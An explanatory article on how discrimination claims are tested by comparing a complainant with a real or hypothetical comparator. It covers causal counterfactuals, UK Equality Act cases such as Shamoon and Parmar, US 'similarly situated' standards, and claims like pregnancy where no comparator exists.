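# The complainant and the comparator: how individual discrimination is tested by comparison

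## The pair and the question it is meant to answer

A complainant is a person who alleges discrimination. A comparator is a real or imagined person whose treatment a court or researcher compares with the complainant's. The two differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law forbids employers, landlords, schools and others to base certain decisions. If the comparator is similar to the complainant in the relevant ways but was treated better, the difference is evidence of discrimination. Courts reason with such pairs, social scientists construct them in field experiments, and computer scientists now search for them in databases or generate them with statistical models.

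Whether a discrimination claim succeeds can depend on who the comparator is, even when the conduct at issue stays the same. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, imagine a university that grants tenure solely on the number of publications. Clara, who has published 12 papers, is denied tenure and files a discrimination claim. If she is compared with Mike, she has no case, because he also has 12 papers and was also denied tenure. But Clara is a mother, and suppose she would have published six more papers if she were not. Then the right comparator might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure, and her claim looks sound.

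Alvarez and Ruggieri do not say whether Clara should be compared with Mike or Vincent, and they say explicitly that neither choice is simply a mistake. Mike matches Clara's actual record, while Vincent matches the record she would supposedly have had without the effects of being a woman. People who agree on every fact about the university can still disagree about which man she should be compared with.

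The six lost papers are an assumption, though some research supports it. The example draws on *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia* (Morgan, Way and colleagues, 2021), which combined a survey of 3,064 tenure-track faculty in the United States and Canada with their publication records. Over the early career, mothers published fewer papers than fathers: 13.1 fewer in computer science, 3.5 in business and 3.1 in history. The gap has narrowed over time. Among faculty whose first child arrived before 2000, women's output over ten years was 61 to 82 percent of that of comparable men, depending on the field; among later parents it was 76 to 110 percent. *Parenthood and care in academia* (Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues, 2026) pooled the existing studies and found average differences, including the one between mothers and fathers, that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The studies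 disagreed so widely that Ruberto and colleagues consider these averages uninformative. Anyone who used Vincent as a comparator at a real hearing would therefore first have to show that motherhood reduced the number of papers Clara published, and then by how many.

### The hypothetical question

Comparing Mike with Vincent is meant to help answer whether the decision would have been the same had the complainant belonged to the other group. Any answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Both "The university would have given Clara tenure had she been a man" and its denial are counterfactuals.

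The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, put the question in almost these words in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), but added a condition. It said the central issue in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had remained the same". Without that condition, the question leaves open how many publications Clara would have if she were a man. The court's wording keeps the number at 12, which points to Mike as the comparator.

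If the decision would have been different had the protected attribute been different, then the attribute was what lawyers call a but-for cause of the decision. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) presents a common view that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others fare better than she does and her race is the cause. On this view, causation is necessary for discrimination, but it does not follow that every difference with such a cause is wrongful.

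### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law distinguishes two forms of discrimination and uses the comparator differently in each. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) sets out the European definitions. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute, measured against how another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow an imagined comparator when no real one exists. The US counterpart, disparate treatment, requires discriminatory intent, whereas an EU employer can discriminate directly without any moral wrongdoing.

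Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The nearest US concept is disparate impact. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that accepts no applicant shorter than 1.70 metres. The rule excludes a large majority of women without mentioning sex, and in *Kalliri* the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a similar height requirement as potential indirect discrimination. If a woman of 1.65 metres compares herself with a man of the same height, she will find that the force rejected him too. He corresponds to Mike, but comparing herself with him doesn't reveal her objection to the rule, which is that far more women than men are too short to qualify.

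If the tenure committee would have promoted a man with 12 papers, it discriminated against Clara directly. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's story, it would not have, since Mike was not promoted either. Clara would then have to argue that counting papers disadvantages mothers more than fathers. This is closer to a claim of indirect discrimination, which the university could answer by justifying its use of the count.

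Complainants initially need only prima facie evidence, meaning enough for a judge to presume discrimination unless the other side rebuts it. Weerts and colleagues explain that the burden of proof then moves to the defendant. In a direct discrimination case, a typical piece of such evidence is a person from another group who was treated better. Some courts require this comparator. The National Law Review's *Dare to Compare! 5th Circuit Reaffirms Comparator Requirement in Discrimination Cases* (2026) describes one such ruling under the usual US framework of proof.

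### Notation, and the two steps of a test

It helps to have a compact way of writing the people down. Following Alvarez and Ruggieri, a profile (x, a, y) describes one person. Here a is the protected attribute, y is the outcome of the decision, and x stands for the person's other traits, or at least those that the tester takes into account. The three academics are:

- Clara: (12 papers, woman, refused)
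- Mike: (12 papers, man, refused)
- Vincent: (18 papers, man, tenured)

Motherhood does not appear in x because the university looks only at papers. A tester who thinks motherhood is relevant has to bring it in some other way.

Every test of discrimination by comparison then has two steps. The tester first derives a comparator, a profile (x′, a′, y′) in which a′ differs from a. The usual rule is that x′ must be close to x. The tester chooses a distance d and a tolerance ε, and accepts anyone outside the complainant's group for whom d(x, x′) ≤ ε. If d is the difference in the number of papers and ε is zero, only men with exactly 12 papers qualify. If ε is two, men with 10 to 14 papers do. A tolerance of six would admit Vincent, but also a man with six papers, whom nobody proposes as a comparator. The argument for Vincent is that the tester should correct Clara's count from 12 to 18 before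 looking for a match, which is different from widening the tolerance.

The choice of d gets harder with more traits. Someone has to decide how much a year of experience weighs against a degree, or whether a gap in employment counts at all. Alvarez and Ruggieri call these decisions normative, because choosing a distance means deciding which differences between people may justify treating them differently. They draw on Peter Westen's old objection that the idea of equality is circular, because the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment has no content until someone has said what makes people similar.

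In the second step the tester compares outcomes. The simplest way is literal: Clara got a refusal, Vincent got tenure, so the outcomes differ. Alvarez and Ruggieri think this too crude for most purposes and define the difference in terms of probabilities. For a tenure decision it is

δ = P(tenure | x′, a′) − P(tenure | x, a),

the chance of tenure for someone with the comparator's profile minus the chance for someone with the complainant's. The reason is luck. A committee might have been in a bad mood on the day it read Clara's file. One toss does not show that a coin is loaded, and one pair of decisions does not show that a process disfavours women. To estimate δ a tester needs many people like Clara and many like the comparator, or else strong assumptions about how such people fare. In the invented university a single pair is enough only because the example stipulates that the number of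 papers settles everything.

The steps can go wrong independently. Even a perfect estimate of δ is useless if the comparator is the wrong person, and a comparison with the right person proves little if chance could easily have produced the difference.

### Why the comparison needs a second person

Comparison would be unnecessary if courts could see directly why a decision-maker acted. Suzanne Goldberg's *Discrimination by Comparison* (2011) attributes the popularity of comparators to the difficulty of determining whether someone acted because of a protected characteristic, since nobody can observe the reason and people accused of discrimination rarely admit to it.

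A second obstacle would remain even if every employer were candid. The hypothetical question concerns two outcomes for the same person, and only one of them ever occurs. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), each unit u (a person, a plot of land, a classroom) has two potential outcomes: Yₜ(u), the result if u receives some treatment, and Y꜀(u), the result if u receives the alternative. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Since u receives only one or the other, we can observe only one of these outcomes. For example, a pupil who spends fourth grade in a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year in the old one.

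Sometimes this hardly matters. In Holland's example, you flick a light switch on and off and feel entitled to say what it does, because you assume that nothing else in the room has changed in the meantime. But the university cannot decide Clara's tenure case again with Clara as a man.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that two units are interchangeable, so that the outcome of one reveals what would have happened to the other. A complainant who points to a single comparator relies on this assumption, which Holland calls unit homogeneity. If Clara puts Mike forward, she assumes that he received what she would have received as a man. Scientists make such assumptions plausible by preparing specimens to look identical in every relevant respect, but Holland stresses that this does not prove the assumption true. The other way is to estimate the average effect over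 a population instead of the effect on a single unit, ideally by assigning treatments at random. This can work very well for the population, but if the effect varies a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit you care about.

Holland would not have applied his framework to Clara in this form. He held that schooling can cause a test score but that a pupil's race or gender cannot, because the pupil could not have been exposed to a different one. Many researchers now avoid this difficulty by studying the effect on the decision-maker instead of the person. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, defines this effect as the difference between the responses that one prosecutor would give to two case files, one describing a Black arrestee and the other a white one, so nobody's race has to change. But the fundamental problem returns, because the unit is now one prosecutor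 making one decision, and that decision concerns only one of the two files.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often take an answer to one of three questions as an answer to the others: whether this person was treated differently because of the attribute, whether this decision-maker generally treats people differently because of it, and whether the groups end up with unequal outcomes. An example from the Seventh Circuit's *Carson* judgment shows that the answers can differ widely. The court imagined an employer who ranks the staff every year and keeps Black workers only if they are in the top quarter, but white workers if they are in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker at the same rank keeps. The court called this race discrimination and added that the employer could not undo it by later hiring another person of the same race.

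Suppose the firm has 100 Black and 200 white workers, and the Black workers rank somewhat higher overall: 40 are in the top quarter, 30 in the second quarter and 30 in the bottom half. Of the white workers, 80 are in the top half. The employer keeps the 40 Black workers in the top quarter and the 80 white workers in the top half, which is 40 percent of each group. This policy is discriminatory, and the 30 Black workers in the second quarter lost their jobs because of it, but someone who looked only at group outcomes would see nothing wrong.

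The opposite also happens. Suppose a university has one department that admits 60 percent of its applicants and another that admits 20 percent, and neither considers sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. *Fair Enough?* (2023) discusses an admissions case with this structure, in which the whole gap between men and women came from their choice of department and none of it from direct discrimination. The admission rates cannot show whether something unfair lay behind those choices.

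Courts regularly meet the gap between a general practice and an individual case, and not only in discrimination law. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a suit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. In the two cases the plaintiffs had singled out for closer attention, the court found that they had not established the second point. Similarly, *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) points out that a plaintiff claiming disparate treatment must show that the adverse action would not otherwise have happened to her in particular, which a finding about a population of plaintiffs does not establish.

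The firm with the two cut-offs shows why. It dismissed 60 Black workers. Thirty were in the second quarter and would have stayed had they been white. The other thirty were in the bottom half, where the employer kept nobody, so they would have been dismissed anyway (taking the rankings as they stand, which a complainant may well dispute). Someone who knew the employer's policy and these totals, but not the individual rankings, could say only that any one of the sixty had an even chance of being a worker who would have stayed if white. To find out whether a particular worker would have stayed, one has to know where that worker ranked and what the employer did with white workers at the same rank.

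## Actual, hypothetical and evidential comparators in court

When an employer ranks every worker, it is easy to find a white worker at the same rank as a Black one, but few employers keep such records. The colleague a complainant points to usually had a different job, a different manager or a cleaner disciplinary record, and the employer will argue that this is why he was treated better. Courts have to decide how similar the two people must be, and what to do if nobody is similar enough. British and American judges have answered these questions so differently that evidence strong enough to win a case in Leicester might not get a complainant in Dallas to trial.

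### The statutory rule in Britain

In Great Britain, under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer discriminates directly against someone if, because of a protected attribute, it treats her less favourably than it "treats or would treat others". The words "would treat" allow a hypothetical comparator, as "would be treated" does in the EU directives. The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 allowed this before the directives did, by comparing a woman's treatment with how the employer "treats or would treat a man".

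Section 23 adds that there must be "no material difference between the circumstances relating to each case". Most disputes are about the word "material", but Parliament settled a few points. In a complaint about sexual orientation, it does not matter that one person is married and the other is in a civil partnership. In a complaint about disability, the circumstances include what each person is able to do. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of a blind woman who applies for a job involving computers and is not shortlisted because the employer wrongly assumes that blind people cannot use them. Her comparator is someone who is not blind but has the same ability to do the job. An employer who rejected her because she really could not do the work would have rejected that comparator too.

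Otherwise judges decide which traits are material, and so must be shared by the comparator, based on the decision at issue. In *Nicholas Jones v The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal quoted an earlier judgment that gave the example of an employer choosing between job applicants. Their academic qualifications may well be relevant if the job needs developed intellectual skills, but not if it consists of manual labour or modelling clothes.

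British judges recognise three kinds of comparator. An actual comparator is a real person whose circumstances do not differ materially from the complainant's. Suppose an employer catches a man and a woman with similar disciplinary records drinking together during working hours and sacks only the woman. The man is her actual comparator. This example is adapted from one by Lord Rodger, a judge in the UK's highest court. Lord Hoffmann, another judge there, remarked that such simple cases may be rare in ordinary life. When no real person fits, the tribunal can imagine a hypothetical comparator, who matches the complainant in every material circumstance but does not share the protected attribute. An evidential comparator is a real person whose circumstances differ too much from the complainant's to satisfy section 23. That person's treatment cannot meet the legal definition by itself, but it can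 help a tribunal work out how the employer would have treated the hypothetical comparator.

### The two chief inspectors in *Shamoon*

The leading case on building a hypothetical comparator is *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided under similar legislation for Northern Ireland. Barnett (2003), in *House of Lords*, summarises the facts. Chief Inspector Shamoon worked in a police traffic division with three regions, each of which had a chief inspector who appraised junior officers. The officers' union was unhappy with how she conducted some appraisals and asked her superintendent to stop her doing them. The superintendent agreed, while the other two chief inspectors, both men, continued to appraise junior officers.

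Shamoon claimed sex discrimination, and the original tribunal accepted the two men as comparators. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the House of Lords held that this was an error of law. Lord Nicholls explained that her situation and the men's had to be the same in all material respects apart from sex. People had complained about Shamoon but not about the men, so at first sight the tribunal had not compared like with like.

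But Lord Nicholls pointed out that whether the complaints were a material difference depended on why the superintendent had acted. If they had nothing to do with the decision, the difference was immaterial and the two men might be good comparators. A tribunal would therefore need to know the reason for the treatment before it could identify the comparator, even though the comparison was supposed to reveal that reason.

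Using a hypothetical comparator doesn't remove this circularity. Lord Nicholls's was a male chief inspector whose conduct had drawn similar complaints and representations from the union. Everyone knew that the men had kept their appraisal duties, but nobody had seen the superintendent deal with a man about whom officers had complained. To decide what the superintendent would have done, a tribunal again has to form a view about why Shamoon lost her appraisal duties.

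Lord Nicholls concluded that a tribunal may start by asking why the complainant was treated as she was. Tribunals normally decided first whether the complainant had been treated less favourably than the comparator, and only then asked why. He regarded these as parts of a single question, which a tribunal need not always split. If the tribunal finds that sex was the reason, it will usually have little trouble concluding that a man would have been treated better. If it finds another reason, the claim fails and the argument about the comparator is unnecessary. The Lords accepted that losing the appraisals was a detriment to Shamoon, but not that her sex was the reason for it, so she lost.

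A tribunal that starts with the reason for the treatment still needs evidence of that reason, and the way other people were treated is often the best available. In the same case Lord Scott described real comparators as "tools" that may or may not justify an inference of discrimination. The more they differ from the complainant, the weaker the inference, but the treatment of someone who does not meet the statutory test for a comparator can still be evidence. The treatment of the two chief inspectors could have been used in this way, but it would have been weak evidence because they differed from Shamoon in the respect that seemed to explain her treatment.

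### Who has to prove what

Under section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*, if there are facts from which a court could conclude, in the absence of any other explanation, that discrimination occurred, the court must find that it did unless the employer shows otherwise. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) that the employer knows why it acted, while the complainant can only draw inferences from outward conduct. But it would be too much to make employers disprove every bare accusation.

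A complainant has to establish more than a difference in treatment. Suppose a Black applicant shows that an employer rejected her and hired a white applicant. Under the Court of Appeal's 2007 *Madarassy* judgment, the difference in race and the difference in treatment do not by themselves shift the burden of proof to the employer, because they show only that discrimination is possible. The applicant also needs something that points to race as the reason.

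The official notes on section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010* describe a stronger case. A man of Chinese origin applies for promotion and is not interviewed, while several white colleagues with less experience and fewer qualifications are. These colleagues are not a close match, but the mismatch helps him, because being passed over for someone less qualified is stronger evidence of discrimination than being passed over for someone better qualified. A distance d does not capture this difference if it treats a less qualified comparator like an equally distant but better qualified one.

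At this stage the tribunal must ignore the employer's explanation but not the facts the employer presents. The employer may show, for instance, that the supposed comparators were in a different situation, or that the manager was rude to subordinates of every race. If the burden shifts, the employer must satisfy the tribunal that the protected attribute played no part in its reasons, so it fails if race was even one reason among several. The employer's reason may be unfair or even discreditable, provided it has nothing to do with the protected attribute.

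Complainants can fail because they do not know who their comparators are. Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, applied more than 30 times for management and IT jobs at Royal Mail and never got one. Thompsons' *No shifting burden* notes that he had no evidence of the successful applicants' race or national origin. He therefore could not show that they were appropriate comparators, and he lost. In *Jones*, the employer at first refused to reveal the other candidates' protected attributes, citing data-protection law. Dr Jones did not learn that the successful candidate was white until a preliminary hearing in June 2020, almost 15 months after the interviews, when a judge told the employer's lawyer to find out.

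### *Parmar*, step by step

The Court of Appeal's *Leicester City Council v Parmar* (2025) shows how these rules work together. Bindu Parmar, a social worker of Indian origin with over 30 years' experience, was a head of service in the council's adult social care division. In January 2021 the division's director, Ruth Lake, started a disciplinary investigation against her and temporarily removed her from her post. Another director took over the investigation and ended it in May, telling Parmar there was no case to answer. Parmar claimed race discrimination and won in the employment tribunal, which hears the evidence and finds the facts. The council appealed twice, on points of law only, and lost both times.

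Parmar relied on a hypothetical comparator, a white British head of service in the same or similar circumstances. To work out how Lake would have treated such a person, the tribunal looked at how she had dealt with real white colleagues, whom the judgments identify by initials:

- HM, another head of service, swore so loudly after a phone call that several people in an open-plan office heard her. Lake spoke to her and left it there. HM later announced by email that her team would redirect callers to Parmar's section, which contributed to a collective grievance by the team leaders there. Lake again took no disciplinary action.
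- JD, who led a training course, faced a complaint from a participant who felt that JD had publicly humiliated her. Lake offered mediation.
- AE, also a head of service, sent angry emails disparaging Parmar and her section. Lake did not investigate her either.

The evidence also showed that Lake had commissioned disciplinary investigations against two other employees of comparable grade, both of Asian origin like Parmar, and against no white employee at that level.

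The tribunal held that the burden had shifted. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Leicester City Council v Mrs B Parmar* (2024) explains that the main reason was the disparity between Parmar's treatment and that of the white employees. Another reason was that the allegations against Parmar specified no identifiable misconduct. One allegation was that she had victimised a particular worker, but Lake, who interviewed nine witnesses, never interviewed him. The tribunal also counted against the council its failure to disclose recordings and notes of interviews.

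The council then had to prove a non-discriminatory reason. The tribunal considered seven explanations and rejected them all. For example, Lake said that the human resources department had agreed to the investigation, but the decision was hers. She said that she needed a formal procedure to gather evidence, but she often made informal inquiries. She also said that she had raised concerns about Parmar's tone before, but the council had not put the relevant emails in evidence. The tribunal concluded that Lake would not have investigated or removed a white head of service in the same or similar circumstances. It thus answered the hypothetical question directly, without finding an actual comparator.

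In the Court of Appeal, the council mainly argued that the tribunal had in effect treated the white managers as actual comparators and overlooked how their circumstances differed from Parmar's. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, with whom the other two judges agreed, rejected this. The tribunal had used the managers as evidence, as the council itself had urged. Whether they were similar enough to support an inference was a matter of fact and degree for the tribunal. It had described what each person did, so the similarities and differences were obvious and it did not have to list them. It also did not matter that two Asian employees were too few for statistical significance, because they were part of the overall evidence and the council, not Parmar, had the details of their cases.

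The comparisons are still open to dispute, since swearing in an office is not much like a series of complaints about how someone runs her section. The council also objected that the tribunal had judged the seriousness of the allegations with hindsight, once the investigation had come to nothing. The tribunal answered that Lake must have known from the start that there was nothing of substance, because her own letter named no specific misconduct. It also noted that Lake had acted after Parmar accused her of unconscious racial bias. If that accusation had been her only reason for acting, the right comparator would have been a white manager who had accused her of the same thing, and the claim would have been for victimisation, which the Act treats separately. The tribunal was satisfied, however, that race had played a part.

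### Six questions, and what not to copy into the comparator

A few weeks before the *Parmar* ruling, the Employment Appeal Tribunal had used *Jones* to list the questions that may arise in a claim of direct discrimination. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. What is the treatment at issue?
2. Did the employer treat another person differently?
3. Were there material differences between that person's circumstances and the complainant's? If not, the person is an actual comparator. If so, he may still be similar enough to be an evidential one.
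4. Would the employer have treated a hypothetical comparator differently?
5. Are there facts from which the tribunal could conclude, without any other explanation, that the employer discriminated?
6. If so, has the employer shown that it did not?

Malik and Singh, in *Close—but close enough?*, call this a six-stage test and stress that the treatment comes before the comparator. *Jones* shows what can go wrong otherwise. Dr Jones, who is of African-Caribbean descent, applied for a job at Public Health England. Two interviewers each gave seven answers a mark out of five, so the maximum score was 70. Jones scored 52.5 and came second of four. Candidate B, who is white, scored 55.5 and got the job.

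The employment tribunal refused to accept B as a comparator, partly because his qualifications and experience differed from Jones's. Yet it had found that the interviewers started with a clean sheet and took no account of qualifications. The appeal tribunal pointed out that these findings were incompatible, because a difference that the interviewers ignored could not be material to the interview. The employment tribunal should have considered whether B was an actual or evidential comparator and, if he was, compared how the interviewers had marked the two men's answers.

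Instead, the tribunal imagined a white candidate who gave broadly the same answers as Jones, assumed that he would have received the same scores, and concluded that he too would have come second. The appeal judges worried that the tribunal had made the scores part of the comparator's definition, which would have ruled out discrimination from the start, but they decided that it had not quite done so. To take a hypothetical example, if bias had lowered seven of Jones's fourteen marks by half a mark each, he would have scored 56 without it and won. The comparison can reveal that bias only if the comparator is given Jones's answers without also being given his scores. In the earlier notation, the answers belong in x, but the scores are part of the treatment that may be discriminatory.

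In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Ladbrokes Betting & Gaming Limited v Wahida Omi* (2025), Omi, a disabled betting-shop manager, wanted her contract increased from 17 to 30 hours a week. Ladbrokes gave 30 hours to a colleague, Tejas, and argued that her proper comparator was someone who, like her, was inflexible about hours and could not work in many of the shops. But the extra shifts at the shop she wanted did not require much flexibility. The employment tribunal found that managers had assumed she was inflexible because she was disabled, so a comparator with the same supposed inflexibility would have concealed the discrimination. It accepted Tejas as an actual comparator. The appeal tribunal upheld this and added that, even if he had not been an actual comparator, he would have been an evidential one.

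Even the first question on the list can be disputed. Employment Cases Update's report of *Thomas v Tindall Riley & Co Ltd* (2025) describes an age discrimination claim by a woman who refused a job with a total package of £110,000. The employer then offered the role to her comparator at £100,000, but had to pay a recruitment agency another £15,000. She argued that the employer had been willing to spend more on the comparator than on her, although her own offer was higher than the comparator's. Her claim and her appeal both failed.

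### "Similarly situated" in the United States

US courts usually test employment discrimination claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 using a framework from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes it as a framework for circumstantial claims, those without direct evidence of discrimination. The complainant must first establish a prima facie case. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for its decision, and the complainant can still win by showing that the reason is a pretext. Unlike a British employer after the burden has shifted, the American employer does not have to prove that its reason was the real one, because the burden of persuasion stays with the complainant throughout.

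The original prima facie case did not include a comparator. Green, a Black mechanic, had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied for an available job for which he was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The Court mentioned the treatment of white employees only at the later stage, as evidence of pretext. But the requirement that the company kept looking makes little sense when someone complains of a dismissal or punishment, and many courts now ask instead whether the employer treated "similarly situated" people outside the complainant's group better.

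US federal appeals courts disagree about how similar a comparator must be. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, requires "nearly identical circumstances". The Seventh Circuit has favoured a flexible, common-sense comparison. The Eleventh Circuit took a position between them in *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), requiring a comparator to be similar "in all material respects". Such a comparator ordinarily engaged in the same basic conduct, was subject to the same policy, had the same supervisor and shared the complainant's employment or disciplinary history.

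Lewis, a Black police detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against the Taser shock that her department required in training. She compared herself with two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and were given time to improve. The court rejected both as comparators because their cases involved different policies, years and medical conditions. It justified its strict standard by reasoning that discrimination consists in treating like cases differently, so a court has to know that the cases are alike before it can infer anything from the difference in treatment. This reasoning is sound, but only for an inference drawn from the comparison alone. Lewis later persuaded a panel of the same court to let her claims proceed on other circumstantial evidence.

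In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a different extra requirement. Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged discrimination because of her sexual orientation, which has counted as sex discrimination under Title VII since *Bostock* in 2020. The lower courts had required her to show "background circumstances" because she belonged to a majority group. FindLaw reports that the justices unanimously rejected this rule and sent the case back. They did not decide how similar a comparator must be, but they warned against inflexible versions of the prima facie case. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Distinction Between "Majority" and "Minority" Plaintiffs* (2025) describes the initial burden after *Ames* without mentioning a comparator. A qualified applicant must show a rejection in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The law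 firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects the Application of a Heightened Pleading Standard*, thought the Court might be inviting lower courts to relax the framework where the facts call for it.

The Fifth Circuit did not take up any such invitation in *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District* (2026). Bravo, a Mexican-American teacher, had lost his job after six students complained of racially insensitive remarks. He admitted that the court's precedents required a comparator but argued that *Ames* had overruled them. The judges replied that *Ames* concerned rules that burden some groups more than others, and that their own precedents were flexible enough to survive it. Bravo had no similarly situated comparator, so he lost at summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial.

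The judges acknowledged that the Eleventh Circuit had gone the other way in *Tynes* (2023), where it upheld a jury's verdict for the complainant despite the employer's objection that her comparators were inadequate. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that the prima facie case is only an evidentiary tool. The judges also cited critics on their own court. Earlier in 2026, Chief Judge Elrod had written that the circuit's approach "puts on blinders" to the other ways of proving discrimination. The National Law Review describes a growing divide among the circuits. *What To Know As Courts Rethink McDonnell-Douglas* (Adler-Paindiris, Burnette and Shields, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined on 12 January to reconsider the whole framework.

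### How strict matching decides cases

Each additional circumstance that has to match reduces the number of possible comparators, and the reductions multiply. Suppose a dismissed Black employee has 200 white colleagues. If one in five has the same supervisor, 40 remain. If one in four of those does the same job, 10 remain. If one in ten of those has committed similar misconduct, one remains, and if half of all employees have a similar disciplinary record, there is an even chance that this one does. This calculation assumes that the traits are unrelated. In practice, people with the same supervisor often do the same job, which leaves more matches. None of these requirements is unreasonable on its own, but together they can leave the complainant without a comparator before anyone has asked why the employer dismissed her.

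Senior employees have far fewer colleagues to compare themselves with. Shamoon had two counterparts in her division, and the same difference disqualified both as comparators. A small employer may have nobody else in the same job.

Requiring a close match is useful because it leaves fewer innocent explanations for a difference in treatment. How much it disadvantages complainants depends on what happens when no one matches. Section 23 is strict too, but a British tribunal can imagine an exact match and use real people who match imperfectly as evidence of how the employer would have treated that hypothetical comparator. Lord Hoffmann advised tribunals that could reach a conclusion this way to avoid deciding whether any real person met the statutory test. A tribunal also hears all the evidence before it decides whether the burden has shifted. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, by contrast, a complainant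 without direct evidence needs a real comparator to get past summary judgment.

Under that rule, Parmar's case could have ended before trial. HM held the same rank and answered to the same director, but she had sworn in an office and sent a provocative email, whereas the allegations against Parmar concerned her leadership and her section's behaviour. If a judge had considered these circumstances too different, no trial would have examined the vague allegations, the witness whom Lake never interviewed or the missing recordings.

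## Claims for which no suitable comparator exists

Parmar had white colleagues of her own rank whose treatment a tribunal could examine. Some complainants have no such colleagues, and a hypothetical comparator may not help them either. No man can be pregnant, so no man can match a pregnant woman in every circumstance except sex. In other cases a tribunal can describe a comparator, but he must share so many of the complainant's circumstances that he would be treated just as badly.

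### Pregnancy and the sick man

At first, judges thought a claim must fail if it had no comparator. In *Turley v Allders Department Stores* (1980), a British judge held that a complaint about pregnancy could not succeed as sex discrimination, because men cannot become pregnant. Campbell and Smith (2015), in *Direct Discrimination without a Comparator?*, note that the only comparator later courts found for a pregnant woman was a sick man.

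A pregnant woman who is compared with a sick man can bring a claim, but she will often lose. If an employer dismisses her because she will be away for four months to have a baby, and would also have dismissed a man who needed four months off for an operation, she has been treated no worse than he would have been. The comparison ignores the reason for her absence, which only women can have, and considers only its length. An employer who allows no long absences could therefore dismiss every woman who has a baby and still pass the test.

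American courts reached a similar result by different reasoning. Goldberg's *Discrimination by Comparison* recounts how the Supreme Court, in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), considered a Californian insurance scheme that covered many disabilities but excluded pregnancy. The Court divided the population into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons" and concluded that the exclusion was not sex discrimination because the second group included both sexes. Two years later it applied the same reasoning to Title VII, and in 1978 Congress overrode that decision by adding pregnancy to the law's definition of sex.

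This made pregnancy a protected attribute but did not provide a comparator. In 1994 the Seventh Circuit rejected the claim of Ms Troupe, whose employer had fired her for lateness the day before her maternity leave. Judge Posner suggested that she might have won by producing a "Mr. Troupe", who was late just as often for health reasons and about to take a long sick leave at the employer's expense. He doubted that a comparison group would be hard to find. Goldberg thinks it would be in most workplaces, and the Third Circuit acknowledged the difficulty in a similar case in 1997. No one at that workplace had ever taken long disability leave for a reason other than pregnancy, but the complainant still lost.

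In 2004, the Sixth Circuit upheld Wal-Mart's ban on breastfeeding in the public areas of its stores. Only women breastfeed, so the judges found no class of men to compare them with. On this reasoning, a rule that can burden only women is harder to challenge as sex discrimination than one that can also burden men.

### A workforce of one sex

A man could work as a secretary, but the complainant's firm may not employ one. Goldberg cites a secretary who lost her case in the Second Circuit in 1998 partly because her colleagues in comparable positions were also women. A British tribunal could have compared her with a hypothetical male secretary. But as Campbell and Smith point out, if an industry employs no men in such jobs, there is little evidence of how it would treat one.

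Jonker's *Discrimination at a Distance* (2019) argues that the problem can be more than a lack of evidence. Its example is a cheerleader whose team controls her appearance, conversation and social life. If she and a player turn up at the same party, it is her responsibility, not his, to avoid being a "temptation". The squad hires only women. To ask how it would treat a male cheerleader, we could imagine a squad that hires men, but that squad would probably have different attitudes to women and different rules. If we instead keep the attitudes the same and suppose that a man joins by accident, Jonker expects that the team would see him as feminine and impose the same rules on him. The comparison would then show no difference in treatment, even though the rules express a demeaning view of women.

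That last step is a guess about how people would behave, and it may not be necessary. The players do a different job, so they are not actual comparators. They could still be evidential comparators, because her job of dancing on a field does not explain why she must leave the party when a player may stay.

Another of Jonker's examples is a white basketball coach whose employer fires him because his wife is Black. The coach might still be fired if he were Black, since the employer may dislike Black people, but he would keep his job if his wife were white. A comparison can therefore detect the discrimination, but only if the tester changes an attribute of someone other than the complainant.

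### The circumstances of an imagined non-disabled worker

Denise Boesi worked in an Asda warehouse until back pain from a degenerative disc disease kept her off work for more than a year. A physiotherapist reported that she could not stand for longer than ten minutes or bend to pick up an empty box. Asda dismissed her in June 2019, when her doctor had certified her unfit for work until at least mid-September. She claimed direct discrimination and proposed someone who was not disabled as her comparator. The employment tribunal instead imagined a worker who did not meet the legal definition of disability but had been absent for as long, received the same medical advice and given the same answers in meetings. It found that Asda would have dismissed this worker too.

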